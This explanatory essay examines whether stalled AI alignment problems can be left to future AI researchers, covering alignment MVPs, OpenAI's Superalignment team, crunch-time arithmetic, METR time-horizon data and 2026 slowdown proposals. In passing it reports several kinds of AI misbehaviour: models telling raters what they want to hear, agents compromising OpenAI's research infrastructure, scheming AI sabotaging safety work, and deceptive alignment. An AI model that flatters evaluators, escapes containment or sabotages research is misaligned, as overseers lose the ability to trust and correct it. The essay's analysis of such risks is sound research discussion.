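# Leaving stalled alignment problems to future AI researchers

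## What does it mean to leave an alignment problem to future AI researchers?

AI alignment is the work of getting an AI system to pursue what its developers and users intend, including when the system is more capable than they are. No company has a dependable method for doing this. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026), written for the safety organisation Apollo Research, describes the problem as unsolved even at the companies with the most advanced models, and quotes leaders of those companies who agree. Some lines of alignment research have advanced quickly, while others have made little progress after years of work. One response is to leave the slow ones to AI systems, expecting that they will soon do the research faster and better than people can.

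Alignment concerns a system's motives, not its ability. An aligned system may try to do what its user asks and fail because it isn't capable enough. In an example from Transformer's *Can we ever trust AI to watch over itself?*, an article on automated safety research, a system that writes phishing emails for a swindler is aligned with the swindler. Alignment gets harder as systems improve, because most present methods depend on people judging the system's work. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, the most familiar of these methods, people rate a model's answers, and training makes answers like the highly rated ones more likely. That works as long as the raters can tell a good answer from a bad one. OpenAI's *Our approach to alignment research* (2022) conceded that on harder tasks a model might learn to tell its raters what they want to hear.

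A research direction has stalled when sustained effort has brought little progress towards its stated goal. One example is the attempt to fully understand large models through mechanistic interpretability, which explains a neural network's behaviour in terms of the computations inside it. Researchers can trace particular behaviours this way, but nobody has fully explained a model as large as those in everyday commercial use.

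Another is formal specification, the attempt to state in exact mathematical terms what an AI system must and must not do, so that a computer could check a proof that the system complies. Programmers have done this for some well-defined software, but nobody has done it for a requirement like "do not harm people".

### Abandoning, deferring, automating, handing off

In 2024, Google DeepMind's language-model interpretability team worked mainly on sparse autoencoders, which break a model's internal activity into many features that researchers hope people can interpret. Many in the field saw this as the best available route to fully reverse-engineering a large model. Shah and Farquhar (2026), in *A Summary of Recent Work (July 2026)*, report that the team tried sparse autoencoders on various practical tasks, got mostly negative results and moved most of its effort elsewhere. The team now starts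 from concrete safety problems, such as finding out why a model behaved suspiciously, and uses whatever knowledge of the model's internals helps.

Suppose such a team also stops trying to understand large models in full. It may have abandoned the goal because it concluded that the goal is out of reach or not worth reaching. Or it may have deferred the goal because it expects AI systems to do the work later. The two decisions look the same at first, since the same people move to the same new projects. But deferral depends on a prediction that may be wrong, and it requires some continued work. Somebody has to keep the data and the measures of success usable, and notice when AI systems have become good enough for the work to resume. A team that does neither has abandoned the problem, whatever it calls the decision. Shah and Farquhar attribute their own team's move to the poor results and do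 not cite future AI labour as a reason, so the move is closer to giving up on a method. Even that was partial, as the team continued to release sparse autoencoders for outside researchers to use.

People also postpone alignment problems for reasons unrelated to AI labour. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025) is Google DeepMind's plan for AI that matches the most skilled people at most non-physical work. It leaves the novel risks of superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) to future research. Shah, Irpan and colleagues expect capabilities to rise without great jumps, so researchers can prepare for the next few steps and address later ones when they are closer.

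*Can we safely automate alignment research?*, a 2025 essay by Joe Carlsmith, defines an alignment MVP as an AI system that safely does alignment research at or above the level of top human experts. MVP stands for "minimum viable product", the simplest version of a product that does its job. The interpretability team could set an alignment MVP to work on full understanding, or on anything else in the field, and get results at least as good as its own best members would produce. Somebody has to build it first, though, which is a large research project in its own right. Building an MVP is also separate from deciding to stop work on a problem. A company could build one and defer nothing in the meantime, or it could defer one narrow problem to a system far short of an MVP, such as one that is good at labelling the parts of a neural network and little else.

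Carlsmith uses "hand-off" for the point at which people no longer play a meaningful part in ensuring the safety or quality of alignment research. A team can use an alignment MVP without reaching that point. The system could reverse-engineer a model continuously while the team read its explanations as they came, tested them against the model's behaviour, and intervened only on finding a mistake. Hand-off happens when the team stops checking or its checks no longer make a difference.

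Pistillo and colleagues use the word more broadly, for the delegation of all AI research and development to AI agents (systems that carry out long tasks by themselves). They divide it into doing the work, reviewing it and making the decisions. Doing the work is the most delegated of the three. By November 2026 Claude was writing more than 90% of the code that Anthropic added to its own codebase. Review is increasingly delegated too. Anthropic's automated monitors flag roughly 100,000 records of agent activity a week, and people read about 50 of those. These figures cover harmful behaviour on Anthropic's most-used internal platform, so they give little idea of how closely anyone checks the quality of alignment research. People still make most of the decisions about direction and about whether to train or release a model.

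### Where the idea came from

Jan Leike proposed the alignment MVP on his blog, *Musings on the Alignment Problem*, in March 2022, when he worked on alignment at OpenAI. He reasoned that people can solve only a small part of all problems, and that a complete solution to alignment may lie outside that part. He therefore suggested a smaller target, a system aligned well enough to speed up the research needed to align its more capable successors. He thought it was easier to judge whether an idea is promising than to have one, so a model that produced a hundred proposals, or a million, could be useful even if most were bad. Alignment also had more ideas than people to pursue them, and AI researchers would let an organisation turn computing power into progress. One drawback he saw was that a system good at alignment research will probably also speed up ordinary machine-learning research, because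 much of the daily work is similar.

That August, OpenAI made the proposal part of its official plan, which was to train AI systems with human feedback, train them to help people evaluate other systems, and train them to do alignment research. Human researchers would spend more and more of their time reviewing what the AI systems produced, until the systems did almost all of the intellectual work.

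In *Introducing Superalignment* (July 2023), OpenAI announced a new team that would build "a roughly human-level automated alignment researcher" and then run it at large scale to align superintelligence. The team aimed to solve the core technical problems within four years, by July 2027, and OpenAI promised it 20% of the computing power it had secured up to then. Leike and Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's co-founder and chief scientist, led the team.

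The team lasted ten months. Sutskever and Leike left in May 2024, and OpenAI dissolved the group and reassigned its remaining members, about 25 people. OpenAI told Wired, as Quartz reported, that its other research efforts would absorb the work. For *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*, a Fortune investigation, Kahn (2024) spoke to half a dozen people familiar with the team's work, who all said it had never received anything close to the promised share. One of them said that nobody had settled how to calculate the 20%. The sources were anonymous and OpenAI did not answer Kahn's questions, but Leike had already written publicly that his team was sometimes "struggling for compute". The team had published experiments in which a weaker model supervised a stronger one, and according to one of Kahn's sources, the shortage of chips held back anything more ambitious. The episode is good evidence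 about how firmly a company keeps such a promise, but it is hardly evidence about whether an automated alignment researcher can work, since the team never got far enough to try.

### Who holds such plans in 2026

OpenAI still plans to build an AI that can do alignment research, but the plan has changed. In 2023 it wanted a dedicated alignment researcher. In *Research acceleration* (2026), it aims instead for a general automated AI researcher by March 2028, which would work on both deep learning and alignment under human supervision. OpenAI gives the system's possible help with alignment as part of the reason for building it. The company says that people still set its research priorities, and it admits that it does not know how to get safely to full recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems develop their own successors. Pistillo and colleagues cite the same document for their claim that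 companies expect to complete hand-off in 2027 or 2028. A researcher that works under human supervision is not hand-off in their sense or in Carlsmith's, so their claim goes further than OpenAI's stated target.

Leike now leads alignment science at Anthropic, which has run experiments on the idea. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) describes a trial in which copies of Claude worked on a single alignment problem by themselves. Anthropic chose the problem partly because progress on it might help to build more general automated alignment researchers. It cautioned that the copies were not yet general-purpose alignment scientists and that human oversight remained essential. After another study published that summer, Anthropic thought that automating the alignment stage of a model's training could soon become practical.

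Google DeepMind has put less emphasis on automating safety research. Shah and colleagues accept that AI may have to take on more of the safety work if AI-driven research speeds up development, but they did not design their approach mainly to produce an AI that does safety research. The Decoder, a news site, wrote that they treat automation as a supporting tool, while OpenAI makes it the central goal. By July 2026 the gap had narrowed somewhat. Shah and Farquhar write that their team now works on aligning current Gemini models, partly in case near-future versions drive AI research themselves.

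### Why an alignment MVP might be the better target

Carlsmith compares two routes to an aligned superintelligence. In the first, people do all the core research. In the second, they build an alignment MVP and then use it to help align a superintelligence. He argues that if the first route is viable, the second must be too.

Suppose that people could align a superintelligence on their own. An aligned superintelligence would safely do alignment research at least as well as the top experts, so it would count as an alignment MVP, and some weaker systems plausibly would too. Building an MVP is therefore no harder than building an aligned superintelligence, so these people could also build an MVP. They would then have better or faster research than their own to draw on, and could still go on to align a superintelligence.

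People may be unable to align a superintelligence directly but able to align a system about as good as the best human researchers. That system, working with them and with its own improved successors, might then be able to align a superintelligence. In that case, only the MVP route is open. Where both routes are open, Carlsmith thinks the MVP route will probably be faster with the same resources. He points out that nobody expects people to build a superintelligence by hand either. People usually expect AI to take over capabilities research step by step, and he sees no reason to expect anything different for alignment.

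In his notes, however, he says that an MVP that is faster than top experts but no better would only speed up the work. That matters a great deal if time is short, but it is a weaker advantage than insight that people lack. Both routes may also fail, in which case he sees two options: not building superintelligence, or enhancing human researchers, for instance by emulating human brains on computers.

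### Is an MVP much easier to build?

An MVP is, almost by definition, no harder to build than an aligned superintelligence. But the plan is only attractive if an MVP is much easier, and Carlsmith grants that one can dispute this. Getting an AI to do expert alignment research safely might already involve almost all the difficulty of aligning a superintelligence. People who had an MVP would then have done the hard part unaided, and the plan would have saved them little. Carlsmith doubts this, because he expects superintelligent abilities to bring their own problems. Leike, quoted in Transformer, also calls the MVP "much easier". But OpenAI's 2022 plan, which Leike co-wrote, lists as a limitation that the least capable models that can help with alignment "might already be too dangerous if not properly aligned".

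Much depends on whether a system can be good at alignment research without the abilities that make a misaligned system dangerous. In 2022 OpenAI thought this was possible because it expected to need only fairly narrow systems, language models did not act as independent agents with their own goals, and alignment research did not require unrestricted internet access.

These reasons have weakened. Pistillo and colleagues cite Anthropic's figure of about 30,000 agents working on its research and engineering at any one time in August 2026. In July 2026 OpenAI found that agents had compromised its research infrastructure, and it temporarily shut down the service it used for training. People at both companies still supply much of the research judgement, so these systems presumably fall short of an MVP, yet they already need heavy safeguards. Carlsmith concedes that alignment research takes an AI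 into more dangerous subjects than most sciences do, including computer security and human psychology.

An MVP still seems easier to align than a superintelligence. After July, OpenAI could restrict its agents, study what had happened and change how it trained them, whereas nobody can count on a second attempt with a system that can defeat every effort to contain it. But the claim that an MVP is much easier to align is harder to defend than it was in 2022.

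### From AI labour in general to one problem that waits

All these plans are about using AI labour for alignment research as a whole. The claim that a particular problem should therefore wait is narrower and needs more support. For the interpretability team to be right to stop pursuing a full understanding of models today, AI systems would have to become good at that particular kind of work while the answer could still help. The team's effort would also have to be more useful elsewhere in the meantime, and people would need a way to tell a true explanation of a model from a convincing false one.

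Carlsmith's argument supplies none of these premises, and he does not claim it does. He declines to say how researchers should now divide their effort between automating safety work and doing it themselves. He worries that some will start automating too early, when one more step in AI capability would have made the same work much easier, which is close to the reasoning behind deferral. He also worries that talk of leaving the problem to AI systems will hide how much people still have to do beforehand.

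OpenAI's early plans did not put off interpretability. In 2022 the company said it was investing too little in the area and invited researchers to apply. In 2023 it made an automated search for problems inside a model part of the procedure for validating the first automated alignment researcher. People would have needed that search before they could rely on such a researcher, so they could not leave the researcher to develop it. But searching a model for signs of trouble is a much smaller task than understanding the whole model. A team could reasonably put off full understanding and still have to build the search tools now, with whatever AI help already exists.

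## Why wait for AI help, and would it come in time?

Erik Jenner, an AI safety researcher, has made the case for waiting about his own work. He was studying what happens inside neural networks, partly in order to detect when a model reaches its answer in an abnormal way, and he worried that this was the wrong time to do it. He gave two reasons. They lead to his conclusion only with a further premise, which he did not state and which comes last here:

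1. Future AI systems will be able to do much of this work, so it will go far faster once they exist.
2. People do not strictly need the results in order to use the first such systems safely.
3. Once AI can do the work, there will be enough time to finish it while the results are still useful.

If all of this holds, a researcher gets more done by leaving the work until later and doing something else now.

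The premise about time can be false even if Jenner's own two premises are true. AI systems might become excellent at interpretability and then, within months, help to build a successor that nobody can contain. A full explanation of the older model would then come too late to change anything. Alignment researchers use "crunch time" for the period in which AI can do much of the research and people can still act on the results.

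Jenner's condition about need explains why a team could put off fully understanding large models but not developing tools to search them for signs of trouble. Companies already deploy models that nobody fully understands, although how safely they do so is debatable.

In the meantime, Jenner thought, researchers should work on less speculative ways of using early systems safely, such as the control evaluations of Redwood Research, a safety organisation. These test whether a developer's safeguards would hold even if the model tried to get round them. He also favoured work that later alignment research will need and that AI will not speed up early. Ideally, this work would be hard to automate but would make other work easy to automate. For instance, people might define what counts as a good explanation of a network, then let AI systems search for explanations that meet the definition.

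He did not conclude that everyone should switch, because good definitions are hard to arrive at without doing some concrete research, and he did not much trust his own forecasts of which research AI would take over first. He suggested that the field's mix of projects should perhaps not look extremely different from what it would be if nobody expected AI help.

### The additive model

People in AI safety sometimes say that most of the relevant work will happen at crunch time and that present work is marginal. *Additive versus Multiplicative model of AI-assisted research*, a forum post, traces this view to an additive model, in which people do some of the research, AI does more, and alignment is solved if the total is large enough. The post contrasts this with a multiplicative model, in which people's understanding multiplies what AI labour can achieve, so knowledge gained today is worth more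 later.

To illustrate the additive model with invented numbers, suppose a problem takes 100 researcher-years. Twenty people work on it for two years before crunch time and complete 40 of them. AI systems then do 300 researcher-years of work per year.

If crunch time lasts a year, the AI systems could have solved the problem alone, and the people's 40 researcher-years only bring the solution forward by about seven weeks. If it lasts three months, the AI systems do 75 researcher-years of work, which is enough only when added to the people's 40, for a total of 115. If it lasts a month, the total is 65, and the problem stays unsolved even with the twenty people's work.

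So even in the additive model, early human work makes little difference only if crunch time is long enough to solve the problem without it, or too short even with it. Anyone who uses the model to argue that present research hardly matters is assuming that crunch time will be one of those lengths.

### A choice of order

The twenty people can save money, which may buy computing power later, but they cannot save their two years of work for crunch time. The hours pass whether or not anyone uses them, so the choice is about what to do first.

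Suppose, again with illustrative numbers, that AI will speed up research direction A tenfold in crunch time, but direction B only 1.5-fold. A researcher has one year now and one year in crunch time, and wants to spend one on each direction. One unit of work is what a researcher gets done in a year today.

| Order | Crunch time comes | Crunch time never comes |
|---|---|---|
| B now, A later | 1 unit of B and 10 of A, 11 in all | 1 unit of B |
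| A now, B later | 1 unit of A and 1.5 of B, 2.5 in all | 1 unit of A |

If crunch time comes, doing B first yields more than four times as much as doing A first. If it never comes, because AI help fails to arrive or arrives too late to use, the later year adds nothing. The researcher has then done only one unit of A or one unit of B, so the better choice is whichever direction is worth more by itself.

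Nobody knows in advance which column applies, so the comparison must include the probability *p* of a usable crunch time. Let *a* and *b* be the value of a unit of A and a unit of B. Doing B first has an expected value of *b* + 10*pa*, and doing A first has an expected value of *a* + 1.5*pb*. If a unit of A is worth five times a unit of B, B should still come first if *p* is above about 8%. But if AI speeds up A only twofold, the threshold rises to about 47%. The case for waiting depends heavily on a large speed-up, which is hard to forecast.

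The sum also treats ten units of A as worth ten times as much as one, although later findings may add less than early ones. And it assumes that AI would speed A up tenfold even if nobody had worked on A in the meantime, which is not true in the multiplicative model.

The same reasoning applies to ordinary planning. One safety researcher describes a team that could spend seven months on one large engineering project. It could instead write a detailed proposal for that project, finish ten small ones in six months, and then complete the large one in two more with help from AI agents. The team would finish a month later, but with eleven projects done instead of one. Little can go wrong in this case because the wait is short and the team keeps the large project in mind.

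### When is labour worth most?

Before there were AI research assistants, Toby Ord (2014) asked in *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk* when an hour of work against threats to humanity's survival and future is worth most. His main reason for working later is what he calls nearsightedness. The further off a threat is, the less people know about its form and what would help. Someone who spends ten years trying to make self-improving AI safer may find that she chose the wrong part of the problem, or that ordinary AI researchers would have done the work anyway.

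Ord thought it quite plausible that specific research done in 2014 had less than a tenth of the expected value it would have if done later, partly because people might by then have built tools that made the research easier. This generalizes Jenner's point about speed.

Other work is more valuable when done early. If a large effort is heading the wrong way, correcting it sooner does more good. People who train early have longer to use their skills. Recruitment can compound, since new people recruit others, and Ord guessed that an hour of early recruiting could bring in a hundred hours of labour later. He thought that early work of these kinds could plausibly produce ten times as much value. These figures are judgements rather than calculations, and he suggested that quantitative models might improve on them.

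Ord also named a reason to start direct research early, which he calls serial depth. Some projects have many stages that must be completed in order, like the storeys of a skyscraper, and extra workers do not shorten such projects much. Ord was least certain about this factor, and the business examples he knew of suggested a head start of a couple of years at most.

Serial depth matters a good deal for problems that people plan to leave to AI. A company can run thousands of copies of a system at once, which helps with a search that the copies can divide up. It helps less with a theory that has ten stages, each of which depends on the one before. AI systems may get through each stage faster than people do, but they would still have to wait for any large experiment that a stage includes.

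When Ord wrote in 2014, the median surveyed expert gave roughly human-level AI a 50% chance of arriving by 2040, and the median among the most prominent researchers was 2050. He recommended more work on direction, skills and growth over the next decade, and more research on specific risks after that. That decade is over, and OpenAI aims to have an automated researcher by March 2028. Recruits now have little time to bring in more recruits, and dangerous systems are close enough for researchers to have some idea of what they will look like. By Ord's reasoning, both facts favour direct research now. The expected speed-up from AI is a reason to wait even when a threat is close, but only for research that AI will speed up a lot. His analysis therefore supports waiting on fewer problems today than it did in 2014.

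Some readers wanted more direct work even then. One commenter on the copy cross-posted from the Global Priorities Project argued that people who do interesting research attract others who want to do it, while people who only discuss research attract people who like discussion. The commenter also pointed out that a movement may disband, or a person lose interest, before "later" arrives. Likewise, a team that defers a research problem may no longer exist when the AI is ready. OpenAI's Superalignment team lasted less than a year. Ord had already agreed in part, since he thought some early research was needed to learn whether a risk was credible and which parts of it mattered.

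### Which research will speed up first?

Whether crunch time is long enough depends partly on what else AI speeds up. Jan Wehner forecast that AI will speed up most areas of capabilities research (work that makes AI systems more capable) tenfold before it does the same for most areas of safety research. He defines a tenfold speed-up as a field making as much progress in one year as it would in ten years with today's tools.

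He scored five areas of each kind from 1 to 10 on seven factors: the length of the tasks, the need for insight rather than routine engineering, the amount of data on the field, the quality of feedback, whether labour or computing power is the bottleneck, the risk that a scheming AI (one that covertly pursues its own goal) would sabotage the work, and companies' incentive to automate it. He averaged his scores with scores from Claude, Gemini and ChatGPT, giving his own more weight, and combined the factors into a weighted score. A higher score means AI should speed up the area more easily. The table shows the two most heavily weighted factors and the overall score.

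| Area | Quality of feedback | Labour is the bottleneck | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Safety** | | | |
| Interpretability | 3.9 | 7.9 | 5.5 |
| Alignment theory | 1.4 | 10.0 | 4.0 |
| Scalable oversight (AI help for human judges) | 3.9 | 6.8 | 4.8 |
| AI control (safeguards against a misaligned model) | 4.4 | 8.1 | 5.8 |
| Tests for dangerous capabilities | 3.6 | 7.6 | 5.9 |
| **Capabilities** | | | |
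| Algorithms for initial training | 7.5 | 2.1 | 5.4 |
| Later training methods | 7.4 | 4.4 | 6.2 |
| Training data | 6.0 | 3.9 | 6.2 |
| Software that lets models act as agents | 7.5 | 6.6 | 7.4 |
| Efficiency | 9.1 | 5.3 | 7.1 |

Capabilities research averages 6.4 and safety research 5.2. The two factors in the table nearly cancel out. Capabilities researchers usually have a number that shows whether a change worked, and safety researchers often don't, but capabilities research depends more on computing power, which extra AI workers do not supply. Capabilities research comes out ahead because it has a stronger commercial incentive, needs less insight and carries a lower risk of sabotage.

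Wehner spent about a week on the model and said its results were sensitive to weights he was unsure of. The gap between the averages is also smaller than the spread within each group. Interpretability scores slightly above algorithms for initial training, so a team that hopes to leave interpretability to AI has a better chance of timely help than the headline result suggests. Alignment theory scores lowest by a wide margin, which is bad for the field but gives theorists a reason to work now, since they would gain little by waiting.

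Commenters challenged two of the forecast's factors. One thought that Wehner gave too much weight to scheming, since early AI researchers may well not scheme at all. Wehner agreed that his model should treat the scheming and non-scheming cases separately, but said that his conclusion held even without the scheming factor.

The same commenter thought that capabilities research would become harder to evaluate as models improved. To find out whether a new method makes a model better at week-long tasks, a researcher has to wait while the model attempts them or find a quicker substitute. There are exceptions, such as efficiency research, which holds a model's ability constant and so doesn't need to measure it again. The commenter argued that many safety questions, by contrast, would still allow short experiments. This seems a good point, and it could narrow the gap in feedback quality just when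 long tasks become important. It would not give alignment theory a measure of success, though.

In a separate discussion of Carlsmith's essay, another commenter argued that the disadvantage might be permanent, because capabilities researchers can eventually check their work against revenue and try again after a failure, while alignment researchers rely on human judgement and may not get a second attempt. Carlsmith agreed that capabilities research could very possibly be inherently easier to automate.

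### How much research fits into crunch time?

The order matters because faster capabilities research shortens crunch time. Suppose AI becomes useful for some piece of safety research at one level of ability, and the results come too late once it reaches a higher level. If that progress would take two years at the present pace, a tenfold speedup in capabilities research would cut it to about ten weeks.

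A tenfold speed-up of safety research would fit two years' worth of it into those ten weeks, while a speed-up of 1.5 would fit less than four months' worth. In this simple picture, the amount of safety research that gets done depends on the ratio between the two speed-ups. If Wehner is right, the ratio will start out unfavourable.

Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research has roughly estimated how much research time AI could add, using numbers he calls quite optimistic. AI might make research three times as fast for one year and ten times as fast for another. Half of the benefit might be lost to delays in fitting AI into real projects, to safety precautions, and to the particular difficulty of speeding up safety work. That would leave about six additional effective years.

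A year at three times the normal speed and another at ten times yield 13 years' worth of research in two calendar years. Half of that is 6.5 years. If we first subtract the two years that would have passed anyway, half of the remaining 11 is 5.5. His figure of six lies between the two.

Most of the gain comes from the tenfold year. The total, which counts only the extra years and halves them as before, falls from 5.5 years to about two if the tenfold stage lasts three months, and to one if it never comes.

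Six extra years would be plenty for a project that a good team could finish in two. They may not be enough for a problem that the field has already worked on for six years without solving, unless AI researchers bring something better than more of the same effort. The deferred problems would also have to share those six years, so if researchers postpone interpretability, formal specification and much else, each will get only part of them.

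### How long a task can AI complete?

Neither estimate gives a date at which AI will be able to take on a research project of a given size. The best-known evidence on that comes from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025) defines a model's 50% time horizon as how long people typically take on tasks that the model completes half the time. METR times skilled people on a set of mostly software tasks, has the models attempt the same tasks, and fits a curve for how each model's success rate falls as the human time rises. A model with a two-hour horizon succeeds about half the time on tasks that take a person two hours, however long the model itself works on them.

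METR first estimated that time horizons doubled every seven months. After METR revised its tasks in early 2026, *METR Time Horizons* (2026), a forum analysis of the new figures, estimated growth at about tenfold a year, up from threefold a year before 2024. The analyst expected a slower pace to return in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning made up a sizeable share of spending on computing power. In May 2026 METR estimated a horizon of at least 16 hours for an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model, but warned that its tasks at the time could not reliably measure longer horizons.

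In November METR added much longer and more open-ended tasks in an update titled *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). According to *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026), which relays a report by MIT Technology Review, some capabilities are still improving exponentially, and the earlier chart showed horizons doubling every four months. At that rate, a horizon of 16 hours, or two working days, would grow to a working month in a little over a year.

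A date predicted from this trend needs a wide margin of error. METR's original calculation assumed that a task's difficulty for AI rises linearly with the logarithm of the time it takes a person. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) dropped this assumption and recalculated the horizons of 26 AI systems on 228 tasks. He found that tasks that take a person 2 to 30 minutes are almost equally hard for AI, and that outside that range the relation is close to linear. Going from a horizon of 3 minutes to one of 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold gains.

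The human times are uncertain as well. METR took the average time of the people who succeeded and treated it as exact. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) allowed for the uncertainty and found that a systematic error as large as the differences between people would move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. Counting failed human attempts raised the horizons by 28% to 47%. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. At four months per doubling, a factor of 2.3 moves any forecast date by about five months, which is tolerable for a plan that spans years. ErnestScribbler could not rule out that METR had tested stronger people on the harder tasks, which could change the doubling time.

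A bigger worry for deferral is that the benchmark tasks may not resemble research. Ramez Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026) that they don't, because benchmark designers prefer tasks a computer can mark as passed or failed. He cites internal data from OpenAI and Google, where AI working on the companies' real problems manages much shorter tasks than the forecasts imply. At an 80% success rate, the length of the real-world tasks AI could complete at OpenAI grew far more slowly between June and October 2026 than an extrapolation of METR's chart would suggest.

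METR's update included two tests of judgement, and the models did poorly on both. In one, they designed new evaluations of AI, and METR's staff found none of them useful. In the other, they scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people. These results agree to a fair extent with Naam's criticism. The steep trend holds where success is easy to check, but in much of alignment research it is hard to check. A later section covers what AI systems have already done in alignment research.

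### Is the speed-up already under way?

From August to October 2026, METR had unusual access to Anthropic's internal data and staff. Its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) found that Anthropic was improving its models' performance on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. The estimate is highly uncertain, and the true figure could be from 1.3 to 3 times the earlier pace, as Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reported. METR was confident that faster growth in computing power did not explain the change, and it attributed about 80% of the acceleration to AI, again with much uncertainty.

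Anthropic's researchers still used the models mostly as assistants. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that staff estimated in informal polls that the most capable internal model made them about 12 times as productive. METR treated these estimates as very weak evidence. People gave them with little thought, and speeding up individuals does not speed up a whole company by the same amount.

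Outsiders cannot check much of this. Anthropic had the right to remove non-public information, and METR says the company redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted that the redactions made the work harder to verify. In a statement printed in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he defended them by saying that the details could help other developers go faster.

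METR's measure also relies on tasks that are easy to verify, so it may overstate the real improvement. But it could prove too low if AI takes over more of the research. METR saw no major obstacle to further progress over the next twelve months, but said it had changed its mind about the obstacles several times and was not confident.

Some forecasters had expected less. Greenblatt had predicted a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for 2026, according to Zvi Mowshowitz's commentary *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026). (RSI stands for recursive self-improvement.) In an earlier survey by METR and the Forecasting Research Institute, experts put the chance that AI research and development would accelerate threefold by 2029 at 20%, and forecasters with strong track records put it at 8%.

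In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold for automated research.

The doubled pace applies to capabilities research. It will probably bring AI help sooner, but by the arithmetic above it also cuts crunch time in half. Unless AI speeds up alignment research as much, less of it will get done in the time that remains.

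### Could a slowdown make crunch time longer?

The other way to get more alignment research out of crunch time is to slow down capabilities research. *Additive versus Multiplicative model of AI-assisted research* points out that most people who argue for a pause admit it cannot last indefinitely. Unless they have a very long pause in mind, they must be assuming, like people who defer a problem, that research will go faster later, and that a pause would give this faster research more time.

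In July 2026, 1,386 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development. They did not call for an immediate slowdown.

On 12 September Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called for AI development to slow down, and within nine hours the four biggest AI companies had endorsed his call (Berkowitz, 2026, *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*). Days later, *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (Huamani and Chan, 2026) named the obstacles to a coordinated effort: competition at home and abroad, the pursuit of profit and President Trump's opposition. At the end of the month, several companies signed a voluntary accord at the White House to police themselves.

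On 30 November the companies spoke out again. *AI leaders beg* (2026), an Axios article reprinted by Ya Libnan, describes their proposals. Amodei wanted Congress to consider mandatory risk assessments, independent audits and a pause of 60 to 90 days before a company uses a new model to develop the next one. Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI proposed shared limits on how far superintelligence may exceed human intelligence. Companies would have to prove their safeguards before crossing each threshold. David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's council on science and technology, replied that Amodei's rules would suit large companies that can afford them and shut out smaller ones. Eleven weeks after Amodei's first call, there were no new laws or real enforcement.

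Anthropic took one step by itself, postponing the initial training of its next flagship model by at least six weeks, from November to January, UA.News reported in *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026). Dozens of engineers moved from capabilities work to safety, security and related teams, and more than 100 other employees were following them. Amodei said the company would extend the delay if it was not satisfied with its progress on security by January. He acknowledged that smaller-scale research, which continued during the delay, would make up for some of the lost time.

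Six weeks is short compared with the two years in Greenblatt's estimate, and rivals don't have to wait too. The transfer of staff may matter more, because it moves labour from one side of the ratio to the other.

Amodei's proposed wait of 60 to 90 days would apply to every company after each new model, so the waits could add up to much more time. If a new model made alignment research three times as fast, 90 days with it would yield about nine months' worth of research, and at ten times as fast about two and a half years' worth, before any of Greenblatt's deductions. That assumes companies spend the wait on alignment research, which a ban on using the model for development would not require.

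The ban would also need to clearly distinguish alignment research from development of the next model, and Leike noted in 2022 that much of the daily work in the two is similar. If regulators barred the new model from both, people would have 60 to 90 more days to do alignment research with the older models, but without the new one's help.

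## Does a lack of progress mean that a problem is waiting for AI labour?

The calculations about waiting were based on AI speeding up a research direction tenfold, or at least 1.5-fold. That makes sense if the direction is short of labour. But research can also stall because people lack a tool, have not worked out what to measure, cannot tell a right answer from a wrong one, or want something impossible. In those cases, extra workers may make little difference, however fast they are.

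### Why research stalls

A shortage of people is the easiest cause to recognise, because researchers know what to do next but don't have time to do it. AI is already relieving some of these shortages. In *Alignment is not solved*, Leike reports that over the course of 2025 Claude came to write almost all of the research code and read most of the transcripts, the records of what a model did in a test. Decisions that need research taste, a sense of which ideas are worth pursuing, took up a very small fraction of the time, but they could later limit how much AI speeds up the work. If such decisions take 5% of the time and AI makes everything else instant, the work can go at most twenty times as fast.

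AI labour can also supply a missing tool, provided somebody can say what the tool has to do. But sometimes the missing tool is a more capable AI to study. Researchers worried about deceptive alignment, in which a model behaves well while hiding a different aim, long before any model was capable enough for useful experiments. Carlsmith notes that they can now test some of those ideas. Better models made this possible by giving researchers something to experiment on, and would have done so even if AI had never done any research.

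A missing concept or measure is harder for AI to supply. In *What Alignment Research Automation Should We Expect?*, Africa (2026) reports that his team explicitly acknowledges in three of its five research agendas that it hasn't found the right crisp questions. Researchers talk about a model's "persona", for instance, but they could formalise it as a state the model tends to return to, as a hidden variable behind its behaviour, or as a cluster in its internal activity. An AI can propose twenty formalisations, but a person then has to judge which one captures the concern. Africa expects this kind of help to make formalisation perhaps twice as productive, and he expects no larger jump within 18 months of March 2026. He admits that the quantitative evidence is thin and that he knows of no good benchmark for the skill.

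A whole field can also work with the wrong concept. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl et al., 2026) gives the example of the luminiferous aether, a medium thought to carry light. Nineteenth-century physicists widely believed in it, and physicists gave it up only after Michelson and Morley's experiments of 1887 and Einstein's 1905 theory of special relativity. A thousand extra physicists in 1860 would probably have written many more papers about the aether, but they might also have run the decisive experiment sooner. Extra labour can therefore help to correct a wrong concept when experiments can contradict it.

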